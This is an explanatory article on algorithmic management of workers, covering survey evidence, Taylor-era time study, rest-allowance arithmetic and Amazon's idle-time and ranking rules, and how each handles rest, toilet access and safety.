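# AI management of workers and the neglect of rest, toilet access and safety

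## What it means for software to manage workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence (AI), to fully or partly automate managers' tasks: assigning work, scheduling, monitoring, evaluating and disciplining. Researchers first studied it mainly on ride-hailing and delivery platforms, but warehouses, call centres and offices with ordinary employees now use it too. These systems often measure output exactly but measure workers' bodily needs poorly or not at all, and much of the dispute about them concerns that difference.

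In a warehouse, for example, a picker collecting goods for customers' orders logs in to a handheld scanner, which shows the first item and its shelf. The picker walks there, takes the item and scans its barcode. The scan confirms that the item is correct and records the time, which the software uses to work out how long the item took. The next item appears at once. The software also calculates how many units the picker handles per hour and compares that rate with a target. In the strictest warehouses, it then ranks the pickers and lists the slowest for a supervisor, who may coach them, warn them or start the dismissal process. A four-minute gap between scans looks the same in the record whether the picker stopped to find a toilet, ease a sore back or chat.

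### Monitoring, management and automation

*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes between digital monitoring, algorithmic management and automation. Digital monitoring is the systematic collection of data about work and workers. Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct, coordinate or evaluate people based on such data. Automation is the replacement of labour by machines. In the picker's warehouse, a log of scans that nobody acts on is just monitoring. The log becomes part of algorithmic management once software uses it to set targets, rank workers or issue warnings. A robot that fetched items in the picker's place would be automation. Monitoring and management usually arrive together, because an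 algorithm that directs people needs data about them.

Very little in the picker's shift requires AI. Comparing a rate with a target takes one subtraction, and finding the slowest workers takes a sorted list. This matters legally because the EU's AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, as the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) make clear. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the guidelines exclude systems whose rules come solely from people. Privacy World's *The ReAIlity of What an AI System Is* (2025) adds that they also exclude databases, hand-written scripts and forecasts from historical averages. A scan log, a rule that flags the slowest twentieth of the staff and a rota built on last year's average demand would all seem to fall outside the Act's definition. The exact boundary is disputed,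 however. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the guidelines contradict the Act's own recital on optimisation methods, and that how long a system has been in use should not affect whether it counts as AI.

Some management tools are AI by any definition. In British telecoms and finance call centres, 81.3% of the workers and representatives who answered one recent survey reported constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis, in which software estimates the emotional tone of a call. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) also relays union representatives' reports that such scores can change variable pay by up to 40%. Whether a tool legally counts as AI determines which rules bind the employer, but it doesn't affect how tired a worker gets, and a target from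 a spreadsheet can be as hard to meet as one from a neural network.

### What counts as a need

A need is something that harms a worker when denied, whatever the worker prefers. A picker who likes the early shift or music over the loudspeakers may be disappointed without them. But a picker who works ten hours without a pause becomes exhausted, even after gladly giving up breaks for a bonus. Consent and job satisfaction surveys therefore do not settle whether a system has met a worker's needs.

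When software paces or schedules work, it most directly affects four needs: rest, access to a toilet, freedom from injury and predictable hours. The first three are clearly physical. Predictable hours are a less obvious need because some people enjoy an irregular week, so calling them a need depends on evidence that unpredictable shifts still harm sleep, health or family life. All four needs are matters of degree. Most people can wait ten minutes to use the toilet but not four hours, and the limit is different for a pregnant worker or one with bowel disease. Any single limit an employer sets for everyone, even a generous one, will therefore be wrong for some workers.

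### How common the tools are

The fullest evidence from employers comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. Its *Algorithmic management in the workplace* surveyed mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about the software their firms used. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, the polling company Ipsos did the fieldwork between June and August 2024, and the managers answered for workplaces with 20 or more people. The questionnaire covered fifteen uses of software, including allocating schedules, tracking work speed, setting targets and sanctioning poor performance.

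| Share of firms with software to: | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| do at least one of the fifteen tasks | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The top row doesn't show how differently firms use these tools. As Stan points out, a French firm with a rota program and an American firm with speed tracking and automated warnings both count as users. In the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers report ten or more of the fifteen tools, while European firms most often have three to five. Software monitors the speed of work in 72% of American firms and 15% of European ones.

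Stan attributes the gap in sanctions to the law. The summary in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists regulation only as one possible reason for low adoption of the more consequential tools, alongside the attitudes of firms and workers and the relations between them. Some of the gap may also reflect differences in how candid managers are. A German manager who has to answer to a works council (an elected body of employees with legal rights to be consulted or to give consent) has reason not to describe a program as a tool of punishment. That could explain a few percentage points, but hardly the difference between 67% and 4%.

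Two of the fifteen uses, monitoring fatigue or alertness and monitoring health and safety, directly concern the worker's body. European firms are less likely to adopt tools that gather health information than tools that record working time, completed tasks or speed. Privacy is a good reason for this restraint, but as a result a firm may record precisely how fast somebody works without recording how worn out they are.

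Nearly two-thirds of managers whose firms use the tools had observed at least one problem with them. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), followed by difficulty in following the software's logic and inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health (27% each). *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, by the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD (TUAC), treats the health figure as grounds for immediate action because it came from management. The figure does carry some weight, since managers have little to gain by criticising their own firm's systems. But only a minority of managers reported the problem, and their answers covered physical and mental health together, so the figure cannot show whether the trouble was missed breaks, strained backs or anxiety.

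Surveys of workers give lower figures than the OECD's. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues used telephone interviews with 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They found that software automatically allocates the working time of 24% of EU workers and records the working hours of 37%. About 7% of workers, many of them in mining, transport and logistics, have software that both tracks their physical location and directs their work, and they report more stress and less autonomy. Another 9%, most often in finance and insurance, have software that tracks their activity on the job and evaluates them, and the researchers found no significant harm to this group. These are associations, and logistics jobs may have been more stressful before they involved any such software. Still, they suggest that different forms of algorithmic management have different effects.

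The most recent figures come from a Eurobarometer opinion poll that the European Commission published in October 2026. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. Among the users, 36% use it to monitor performance and productivity and 30% to plan logistics and staff schedules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Those groups make up roughly 15% and 13% of all the companies surveyed. The most common use was customer service, so the 42% includes any firm whose only AI is a customer chatbot. The poll left out the largest companies, which include the operators of the biggest warehouses.

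Of these employers, 49% do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff, though three-quarters expect the technology to improve job quality. About 90% say that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions are fully automatic. This is only partly reassuring, because software can still determine which workers a supervisor considers warning, for example by producing a list of the slowest pickers.

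Surveys differ in good part because they define algorithmic management differently. The OECD counts even the mere collection of worker data, and acknowledges that its high totals reflect this breadth. Only months before the OECD's fieldwork, the employers' federation BusinessEurope wrote in *Algorithmic management at work* (2023) that uptake in traditional workplaces was low. If the term covers only software that allocates shifts or evaluates staff, the European figures are much closer to that description than the headline figure of 79% suggests.

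### The employers' case

Besides lower costs, employers can cite the prospect of more consistent and objective decisions, because software can apply one rule to everybody, while a human supervisor can play favourites, forget or have a bad day. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said that the tools had improved the quality of their decisions, chiefly through more information, greater speed and more freedom to decide. American managers commonly thought that the software reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more inclined to see no effect or an increase. These findings are managers' opinions of their own decisions, which are weak evidence that the decisions got better.

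*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that randomly divided warehouse pickers into two groups. One group scanned a barcode and received pick lists of about 20 items each from a machine, while the other group got theirs from a person. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the study took place in 2019 and involved 50 workers, all paid hourly. The researchers measured how fast each worker completed the lists, adjusting for the number of items, and asked the workers after their shifts how fair they found the assignment.

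Pickers who got their lists from the machine worked 17.9% faster, or 15.6% faster after adjusting for workload, time of day and the workers' characteristics. They also rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference. The effect lasted beyond the first day, so novelty alone does not explain it, and a second experiment with other warehouse workers gave similar results. The gains were largest among workers who cared most about fairness.

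The person handing out lists was secretly following the same algorithm, as the Olin Blog of the business school at Washington University in St. Louis explains, so the experiment varied only the workers' belief about who had chosen their tasks. It did not compare an algorithm's judgement with a manager's. In Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, Bai likewise concludes that the workers' trust in the procedure was what mattered, whether or not its results were any fairer. The result is useful to employers and is evidence against the assumption that workers always resent direction by machine, but it is less informative about workers' needs. Workers can think a process fair while it wears them out, and a study of 50 people over 15 days is too small and too short to show whether picking 16% faster leads to more fatigue or more injuries.

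Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to the difficulty of simulating AI management in a laboratory, and notes that people value a machine's impartiality most when they expect a human boss to be biased.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested what the Alibaba study held constant. At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, an algorithm actually replaced managers in choosing cases for some of the legal analysts, while managers still chose for the rest. The algorithm selected and ordered cases to get as many as possible finished within each analyst's capacity. Across 1,405 cases and 95 analysts, it lowered the share completed on time by about 5 percentage points, from roughly 40%. Fines and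 appeals did not change, so the extra time did not improve quality. Suggested completion dates, which the researchers randomised separately, raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mostly where managers still chose the cases.

The test was hard for any formula because the agency had just taken on dozens of temporary analysts, some of whom it had not yet hired when the algorithm drew up their lists. Still, the researchers' explanation is instructive. Team leaders had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and they knew from daily contact who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure, but the agency's data included none of this. A warehouse supervisor may learn in the same way that one picker has a bad knee and another is pregnant, and lighten their work. The supervisor may also ignore this knowledge or make allowances only for friends, and in those cases the employers'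 argument for consistency is strong.

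## Rest as an allowance in the working day

When a supervisor lightens the load of a picker with a bad knee, the allowance is informal and depends on the supervisor's goodwill. Time study, which involves timing the parts of a job to set how long it should take, has a formal allowance. An engineer adds a percentage to the working time to cover rest, personal needs and unavoidable delay. The idea goes back to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who made the stopwatch a management tool in the late nineteenth century. Taylor drove workers harder, as critics often point out, but he also wrote at length about rest.

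### Taylor's pig iron

Taylor's best-known case comes from the yard of the Bethlehem Steel Company in Pennsylvania, where in 1899 labourers carried 92-pound bars of iron, called pigs, up a plank into railway wagons. His account in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) starts with earlier experiments at another steelworks. He wanted to know how much heavy work a strong man could do every day for years without harm, so his assistants timed labourers and converted their work into foot-pounds of energy. They found no consistent relation between the energy a man spent and how tired he became.

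Carl Barth, a mathematician on Taylor's staff, eventually found from the data that tiredness depended on how long the arms were under load. A man who stands still holding a pig of iron does no mechanical work, yet he tires about as fast as a man who walks with it. By Barth's rule, a first-class labourer handling 92-pound pigs could be under load for only 43% of the day and had to be free of it for the other 57%. With 46-pound half-pigs he could be under load for 58% of the day, and he could carry a light enough object all day.

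Taylor argued that a labourer left to himself would chase the higher wage, skip his rests and be exhausted before noon. A man with a watch therefore stood over a worker Taylor calls Schmidt and told him when to lift, walk and sit down. According to Taylor, Schmidt's daily output nearly quadrupled, from 12.5 tons to 47.5, while his daily pay rose by 60%, from $1.15 to $1.85. The company's wage cost per ton therefore fell from about 9 cents to 3.9. Only about one man in eight in the gang of 75 could keep up this pace. Taylor says that almost all of the others got different jobs at Bethlehem, but the rule did not describe a safe day's work for them.

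By the figures in Taylor's footnote, the man spent most of the 57% walking back with empty hands, rather than resting in the ordinary sense. The footnote puts the loaded share at 42%, or 252 minutes of a ten-hour day. He carried 1,156 pigs a day and walked 36 feet with each, at 0.006 minutes per foot, so the walks back took roughly another 250 minutes. That left about 98 minutes, a sixth of the day, for sitting down and everything else. The walk back did relieve his arms, as Taylor points out, but it also added eight miles a day to the eight he walked under load.

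Historians have since found much wrong with the story. In *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, Wrege and Hodgetts (2000) worked almost entirely from primary sources and concluded that the anecdote was erroneous. Schmidt's real name was Henry Noll, and ExplorePAHistory's *Henry Noll* credits him with 45 tons a day. Taylor's associate Morris Cooke used the story for a book he was assembling in 1907, and *Letter to the Editor*, in a management history journal, compares his embellishments to those of a reporter with dull material.

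The origin of the 47.5-ton target matters more for the question of rest. According to Stewart's *The Management Myth* (2006), Taylor offered ten powerful Hungarian labourers double wages for a trial, and they loaded 16.5 tons in just under fourteen minutes. He scaled this up to 75 tons per man per day, then took off about 40% for meals, toilet visits and rest. The Hungarians refused to work to the resulting target, and only then did Taylor turn to Noll. Stewart, a former management consultant, is writing a polemic. If he is right, though, the target came from a short burst of fast work and a rough deduction, and Barth's careful rule about loaded arms had little to do with it. Taylor said under questioning in Congress that his adjustments in other experiments had ranged from 20% to 225%. With a range that wide, the adjustment could affect a target far more than the stopwatch reading.

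Taylor described a better rest scheme at a factory that made steel balls for bicycle bearings. About 120 young women inspected the balls for ten and a half hours a day. They voted unanimously against a shorter day, but Taylor cut it in steps to eight and a half hours at the same daily pay, and he reported that output rose with every cut. The inspectors still grew nervous after about an hour and a half of continuous work, so Taylor gave them four ten-minute breaks a day, one after each hour and a quarter. They had to stop work during these breaks and could walk about and talk.

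In the end, 35 women did the work of 120, more accurately and for 80% to 100% higher pay. Taylor himself attributed most of this result to replacing inspectors who had slow perception, so it cannot be credited to the breaks. Unlike most later allowances, however, the forty minutes of rest came at fixed times in the day, and nobody had to work faster to earn them.

### Fatigue becomes a research subject

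Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, American consultants who filmed workers' movements to find the least tiring ones, argued in *Fatigue Study* (1916) that a little tiredness passes quickly if rest comes at once, but that twice the fatigue needs more than twice the rest. The timing of rest therefore matters as well as the total, and several short breaks can do more good than one long break at the end of a shift.

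The Gilbreths tested scheduled rest on women who folded handkerchiefs for piece rates. They divided each hour into ten periods of six minutes. In each of the first nine, the women worked for five minutes and rested for one. They sat for some of these periods, stood for others and chose their position for the remainder. In the tenth they walked about or talked. That made 15 minutes of rest an hour, except in the hours before lunch and closing time, when they worked through the last period. The women folded more than three times their previous best and said that they were less tired. But the Gilbreths had also changed the tables, the layout and the folding method, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from resting.

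Their advice on uncertainty is still sound. They admitted that they could measure motion far better than fatigue, which was still "the elusive factor". They therefore told managers to allow more rest than the records seemed to require, to let any error favour the worker, and never to shorten an established rest period.

During the First World War, British munitions factories ran very long weeks, and the government appointed a Health of Munition Workers Committee. Its investigators, including the physiologist Horace Vernon, recorded hours and output in detail. The economist John Pencavel reanalysed these records a century later in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015). He found that output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, fatigue reduced what each extra hour added, and workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. This finding concerns the length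 of the week, so it does not show how often workers should pause within a shift. The Industrial Fatigue Research Board studied that question between the wars.

American researchers ran the most famous trials of rest breaks in the 1920s, at the Hawthorne telephone equipment works near Chicago. As Stewart recounts, a small group of women who assembled relays received two five-minute breaks a day, then six, then a shorter day and free refreshments, and output rose each time. When the researchers withdrew all these changes, output barely fell. Elton Mayo of Harvard concluded that team spirit explained the results. However, the researchers had replaced two uncooperative women during the trials, and the group earned considerably more than before. All these early studies share the weakness that breaks were introduced together with better pay, new methods or different workers.

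### How the formula counts rest

In its usual modern form, the calculation is:

standard time = observed time × performance rating × (1 + allowance)

The observed time is the time on the stopwatch. The performance rating adjusts it for the pace of the person timed. Somebody who works at a normal pace is rated 100%, and somebody faster is rated higher, which lengthens the time for everybody else. Multiplying the observed time by the rating gives the normal time. Applying the allowance to the normal time gives the standard time, which is how long the job officially takes.

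Taylor's *Shop Management* (1911) contains a version of this formula. The time to dig and wheel away a cubic yard of earth is the sum of the times for the separate operations (filling the barrow, wheeling it, dumping it and so on) multiplied by (1 + *P*), where *P* is the allowance for rest and necessary delays. Taylor puts *P* at 27% in the worked example.

Today's customary percentages come largely from *Introduction to Work Study*, the manual of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency. *Complete Guide to ILO Fatigue Allowances*, by Cronometras, a vendor of time-study tools, gives the manual's usual figure for personal needs, such as toilet visits and drinking water, as 5% of basic time (also called normal time). Many firms use 5% to 7%. Basic fatigue commonly adds another 4%, a figure suited to light, seated work in good conditions. Further percentages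 depend on the job: typically 2% for standing, up to 7% for an awkward position, up to 5% for bad light and up to 22% for muscular force.

Suppose a picker working at a normal pace takes 10 seconds per item, and the firm allows 5% for personal needs and 4% for basic fatigue. The standard time is 10 × 1.09 = 10.9 seconds, so the target is 330 picks an hour instead of the 360 possible without a pause. The 330 picks take 55 minutes, which leaves five minutes an hour, or about 40 in an eight-hour shift. About 22 of those minutes are for personal needs and 18 for recovery from fatigue. If the firm also added the customary 2% for standing, the target would fall to 324 and the picker would have six minutes an hour.

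Forty minutes is close to what the bicycle-ball inspectors had. The picker's minutes, however, do not appear anywhere in the day. They are whatever remains after 330 picks, so they depend on the picker's own speed:

| Picker's time per item | Time needed for 330 picks | Time left in the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 49.5 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 55 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10.5 seconds | 57.75 minutes | 2.25 minutes |
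| 10.9 seconds | 60 minutes | none |

A picker who is 9% slower than normal has no rest at all, though this person may well be older, injured or tired, and needs the toilet as much as a faster worker does. *Personal, Unavoidable Delay, and Fatigue Allowances for Setting Performance Standards* argues that firms should allow for personal needs and delays in fixed minutes per shift, especially where pay depends on output, because these do not depend on a worker's pace. The target would still have to exclude those minutes. If the firm credits a picker with 40 minutes a day and measures the rate only over the remaining time, a slow picker can at least take the break without falling further behind.

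*Time Standards* (2016) explains that a firm can state the allowance as a share of working time, as above, or as a share of the whole shift, in which case it divides the normal time by (1 − allowance). At 9%, the second method raises the standard only from 10.9 seconds to about 11, and rest from 5 minutes an hour to 5.4. At 20%, the first method gives 10 minutes of rest an hour and the second gives 12. Taylor seems to have mixed the two methods. He defines *P* as a percentage of the day but multiplies by 1.27, as if it were a percentage of working time. If rest and delay took 27% of the day, the multiplier should have been 1.37.

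### Who sets the numbers

The stopwatch reading is the only measured quantity in the formula. The observer estimates the rating by comparing the worker's pace with an idea of normal pace, and small differences in this judgement have large effects. If the observer thinks the picker who took 10 seconds was hurrying and gives a rating of 110%, the standard becomes 12 seconds and the target 300 picks an hour. If the observer thinks the picker was dawdling and gives 90%, the standard becomes 9.8 seconds and the target 367. At the timed pace, this picker could do only 360 in an hour without stopping, so the lower rating cancels the 9% allowance for rest even though the formula still includes it.

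Workers have a reason to slow down when they are being timed, and an observer who suspects this may give them a lower rating. Taylor preferred to time only "first-class men" at their best, then work out how far an average man would fall short. *Shop Management* also describes a fake notebook with stopwatches hidden inside, which let an observer time a man without his knowledge. Taylor disapproved of spying where the results would affect the man, but he thought the device useful where open timing "would only result in a row". Open timing did sometimes lead to disputes, as in 1911, when moulders at the US Army's Watertown Arsenal went on strike over the stopwatch.

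The allowance depends even less on measurement. According to Cronometras' *Work Allowance Calculation*, firms usually set the percentages for personal needs and basic fatigue by policy or agreement. Analysts derive the variable part from tables of points for factors such as posture, force and heat. They come closest to measurement when estimating delays, which they do by sampling what people are doing at intervals over a representative period. Physiological methods can measure fatigue directly, but *Personal, Unavoidable Delay, and Fatigue Allowances for Setting Performance Standards* notes that companies may lack the staff or expertise to use them, and recommends published values instead. A firm can therefore apply a 4% fatigue allowance for decades without anyone checking how tired its own workers get.

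Timing how long people rest does not solve the problem either. Taylor's 27% came from comparing the total time per barrow with the time spent on the separate operations, so it measures how long men stopped on that job, including any necessary delays. They may have wanted to rest longer but feared the foreman, or they may have rested longer than they needed to. The same uncertainty affects any allowance a firm bases on its workers' past behaviour.

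Taylor thought that a time-study expert should set the size of a day's work, and could do it better than a union or a board of directors. Employers have a fair argument for something like this, since a common method protects workers from a foreman's whims, and a union has as much interest in a high allowance as the firm has in a low one. But expertise cannot settle how much tiredness is acceptable at the end of a shift, because that is partly a question of who bears the burden. ISO (2021), the international standards body, has tried to make the technical part more rigorous. Its technical report contrasts the traditional approach with an "ergonomic work allowance", part of a method that also covers measuring the biomechanical load of the job. This is close to what Barth attempted with the loaded arms, and somebody still has to decide how much load is too much.

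### What modern evidence supports

Accident records provide the clearest reason to care about when people rest. Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003), in *Rest breaks and accident risk*, studied injuries at an industrial plant where workers had a 15-minute break after every two hours of continuous work. They compared the number of injuries in each half-hour between breaks. The risk rose steadily, and in the last half-hour it was about twice as high as in the first. The pattern was much the same on day and night shifts, and in each successive two-hour stretch.

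The risk dropped after each break, as one would expect if the breaks helped people recover. If tiredness had simply built up over the day, the second stretch would have started at the risk level where the first one ended. However, the study covers only one plant, and the drop could have other explanations. For example, people may hurry to finish a task before a break and restart slowly after it. The study also cannot show whether 15 minutes was the right length, since everybody had the same. *Updating the "Risk Index"* (Fischer and colleagues, 2017) later pooled field studies of injuries and work schedules. It found that the risk was lower with breaks of any length and rose as the time between breaks grew. Few of the pooled studies dealt with breaks, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

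The allowance formula gives the same result for five minutes of rest an hour as for 40 minutes at the end of an eight-hour shift. Judging by the accident records, the two patterns carry very different risks, because the second means more than seven hours of continuous work. A worker on piece rates or under a strict target may even choose the second pattern and leave early, or take no break and earn more.

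An extra five-minute break every hour would reduce output by about 8%, unless people worked 9% faster in the remaining 55 minutes. Two field trials suggest that they sometimes do. *A field study of supplementary rest breaks for data-entry operators* (Galinsky and colleagues, 2000) compared an ordinary schedule of two 15-minute breaks with one that added 20 minutes a day in five-minute breaks. The 42 operators had less eyestrain and bodily discomfort with the extra breaks, and they entered no less data.

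*Impact of added rest breaks on the productivity and well being of workers* (Dababneh, Swanson and Shell, 2001) reports a similar trial with 30 workers in a meat-processing plant, a setting closer to a warehouse. The trial added 36 minutes of rest to the usual breaks, as either twelve three-minute breaks or four nine-minute breaks. Neither schedule reduced production. The nine-minute breaks also eased discomfort in the legs and feet, so very short breaks are not always better for the same total rest. A trial with 30 or 42 participants can easily miss a loss of a few per cent, which matters to an employer with thin margins, but neither trial showed anything like the loss that the simple arithmetic predicts.

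*"Give me a break!"* (Albulescu et al., 2022) combined 22 samples from studies of breaks lasting up to ten minutes. The breaks made people more energetic and less tired, by about a third of a standard deviation in each case. Performance improved by an average of 0.16 of a standard deviation, which could have been due to chance. Longer breaks were associated with better performance. Much of this research concerns desk work and short laboratory tasks, so it provides only limited evidence about jobs such as lifting boxes for ten hours.

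The evidence on pain is weaker still. A Cochrane review by Luger and colleagues (2019), *Work-break schedules for preventing musculoskeletal symptoms and disorders in healthy workers*, found only six trials, with 373 workers in total. It rated the evidence as low quality and could not establish that more frequent breaks reduce pain or discomfort. The uncertainty is mainly about how long and how frequent breaks should be. It does not support leaving them out, since the trials found little or no loss of output and the injury studies suggest that long stretches without a break are dangerous. Given such evidence, the Gilbreths' rule that errors should favour the worker is sensible.

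### Breaks, waits and time off

All of this research concerns pauses that people could use as rest. A picker whose scanner freezes for four minutes also stops working, but must stand by in case it restarts, does not know how long the fault will last and may worry about the target. Somebody on a break knows when it ends and can sit down or leave. A firm that counts the four minutes as rest has used up most of the picker's allowance for that hour on a fault in its own equipment. The category of "unavoidable delay" is meant to prevent this, but it only works if the firm adds a separate percentage for it, and the 9% in the example includes nothing for such delays.

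The ILO manual has a rule for waits while a machine runs on its own. According to Cronometras' *Application of ILO Allowances*, an uninterrupted wait of less than half a minute does not count as recovery. If the wait is longer than ten minutes and there is no risk of an accident, the worker can leave to attend to personal needs, so the wait can partly serve as a break.

Breaks during a shift cannot replace time off between shifts, which depends on the schedule. The munitions workers who produced little more in 70 hours than in 56 needed shorter weeks, because five-minute breaks would not have given them back their evenings or their sleep. Generous holidays do not replace breaks either, since a free weekend does not lower the risk of injury in the second hour of Monday's shift.

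The picker's allowance of five minutes an hour, if spread evenly, comes to 0.9 seconds after each of 330 items. None of these pauses is long enough to count as recovery under the half-minute rule. To turn them into rest, the picker has to work through them, get ahead of the target and then stop for several minutes. Some employers schedule the pause instead, as Amazon does with short on-screen breaks. Otherwise, the picker's rest depends on how the firm treats a gap of several minutes in the record.

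## How software counts a pause

Amazon's treatment of such gaps is unusually well documented because lawsuits and official inquiries have made many of its internal rules public. The fullest account is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), written by majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. They interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. Spencer (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, calls the report partisan and objects that it relies mainly on interviews with individual workers. Amazon told the committee that 135 people are a tiny fraction of its more than 800,000 US employees. These are fair objections to any claim about how common a practice is, but they matter less for Amazon's definitions and disciplinary rules, most of which the committee took from the company's own letters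 and files.

Amazon measures workers at computer stations by rate, takt time and idle time. Workers told the committee that expected rates were up to 350 units per hour for stowing items in robotic shelving, 450 for picking and 600 for sealing small items in envelopes. Manufacturers use "takt time" to mean the pace needed to meet customer demand, but at Amazon it is the number of seconds between one scan and the next. Some workstations show it on a timer that restarts with every scan. Idle time is time in which the system records no work.

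A pause of several minutes lowers the worker's rate, raises the average takt time and may add to the day's idle time. The reason for the pause comes up only if a manager asks.

### From a gap to a warning

Amazon has changed how it counts idle time. In a 2020 letter quoted by Senator Warren's office (2020), the company wrote that it tracked unplanned gaps of at least five minutes between scans as "time off task" and added them into a daily total. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes a New Jersey worker who was reprimanded at 2:57 a.m. for spending six minutes off task earlier in the same shift. Reuters could not tell whether the notices it saw were typical.

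The campaign group Foxglove (2022) lists the penalties under the older system. A daily total of 60 to 119 minutes led to a final written warning, and more than 120 minutes led to dismissal. Thirty minutes was enough for dismissal if the worker had received a final warning in the previous 12 months.

By 2024 Amazon was using two terms, "unknown idle time" and "time off task". It told the committee that unknown idle time accrues when a worker is logged off the workstation software for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason, or is logged on but inactive. Time off task now means more than an hour of unknown idle time in one shift. This seems more lenient than the five-minute rule, but the definition of unknown idle time sets no minimum length for inactivity while logged on, so it is unclear whether short pauses still go uncounted.

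According to a written warning from December 2023, software recorded 48 minutes of unknown idle time for a worker at an Amazon warehouse in DuPont, Washington, between 7:30 and 12:10. In what Amazon calls a "seek to understand" conversation, the worker told a manager that they had needed the toilet several times. The manager confirmed that the toilet had been open and exempted 14 minutes, which the warning describes as the time spent walking there and back. If that description is accurate, the time in the toilet was not excused. The worker received a first written warning for the remaining 34 minutes.

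Under this procedure, a gap counts against the worker until somebody accepts a reason for it. A worker whose scanner froze has to remember the fault and persuade someone it happened, sometimes long afterwards. In two cases in Amazon's files, more than ten days passed before a manager told the worker about the consequences. One worker told the committee they carry a notebook to record their time in case a manager questions it.

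Amazon deducts some pauses automatically. Its template for time-off-task warnings subtracts 12 minutes for team meetings and 17 minutes for each paid break (Amazon, 2023). The template has no fixed deduction for using the toilet or easing a sore back outside the breaks, so those pauses depend on the manager's judgement.

### Thirteen seconds per scan

One worker told the committee that he had to average no more than 13 seconds between scans over his shift, including any time he spent stretching, using the toilet, talking to a colleague or dealing with a broken machine. A ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks leaves nine hours, or 32,400 seconds, so he has to make about 2,492 scans to meet that average. If he spends ten minutes of that time away from scanning, he has about 12.8 seconds for each scan, and if he spends a total of 40 minutes away, he has about 12.

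A worker with speed to spare can easily work 2% faster to make up for ten minutes away, but his average recovers slowly. If he returns from the toilet and scans every 12 seconds instead of the required 13, he gains one second per scan and needs 600 scans, or two hours, to make up the ten minutes. A worker who can only just manage 13 seconds never makes up the time.

An allowance would lower the target and leave time for pauses. If an engineer finds that the job takes 13 seconds at a normal pace and adds the customary 9% for personal needs and fatigue, the standard becomes 14.17 seconds and the target for nine hours falls to 2,286 scans. At 13 seconds each, these take about eight and a quarter hours, which leaves nearly 45 minutes. The worker can spend ten of those minutes in the toilet and still meet the target without speeding up afterwards.

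The 13-second target might already include some slack. If Amazon based it on what workers had achieved over whole shifts, it would reflect the pauses they took. The targets in a managers' checklist, another of the committee's documents, may also include slack. For a stowing job, the checklist gives an expected rate of 250 units per hour and an expected takt time of 12 seconds. At one scan per unit, 250 units take 50 minutes, which would leave ten minutes an hour. But if the takt time is an average over the whole shift, as the worker with the 13-second target described, 12 seconds implies 300 units an hour and there is no slack. If the firm stated an allowance, a worker could tell a manager how many minutes it had set aside and for what purpose.

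### Targets and ranks based on co-workers

Stephens (2020), an Amazon human resources director, said in a court declaration that before the pandemic the company periodically set its targets at the 25th percentile of rates from the previous five weeks, a level that three-quarters of those rates reached. Amazon still bases its expectations on what the team at a site is achieving, adjusted for factors such as the season. The company argues that it therefore asks only for what the vast majority of workers already do.

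This method has an advantage over the stopwatch because no observer has to guess what a normal pace is. An impossible target would also correct itself by falling when workers' rates fell. However, a quarter of recent rates will always be below a target set at the 25th percentile. The target can also rise without anyone deciding that the work should go faster. If the slowest pickers speed up for fear of a warning, or leave and are replaced by faster people, the next target is higher. If some of them speed up by skipping toilet visits, the rates they reach without those visits help set the next target.

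Amazon also ranks workers directly. In September 2024 it told the committee that it compares each eligible worker's performance in a given week with that of others doing the same work at the same facility. The slowest 5% may face discipline, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, although Amazon says this is very rare. The system covers only entry-level workers at fulfilment centres who have at least 160 hours' experience and have spent at least five hours that week on an eligible job. Amazon says these are a minority of its workers.

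A ranking of 100 pickers always puts five in the slowest 5%, even if all 100 work 10% faster the next week. A picker can leave the bottom group only by overtaking someone else, who then joins it. Luck also affects the ranking, because a broken conveyor can lower a good worker's rate for the week. If all 100 pickers were equally able and luck alone decided the order, each would have a 93% chance of being in the bottom five at least once in 52 weeks. In reality, the same people would often be there week after week, and they might well include those who are injured or need the toilet more often.

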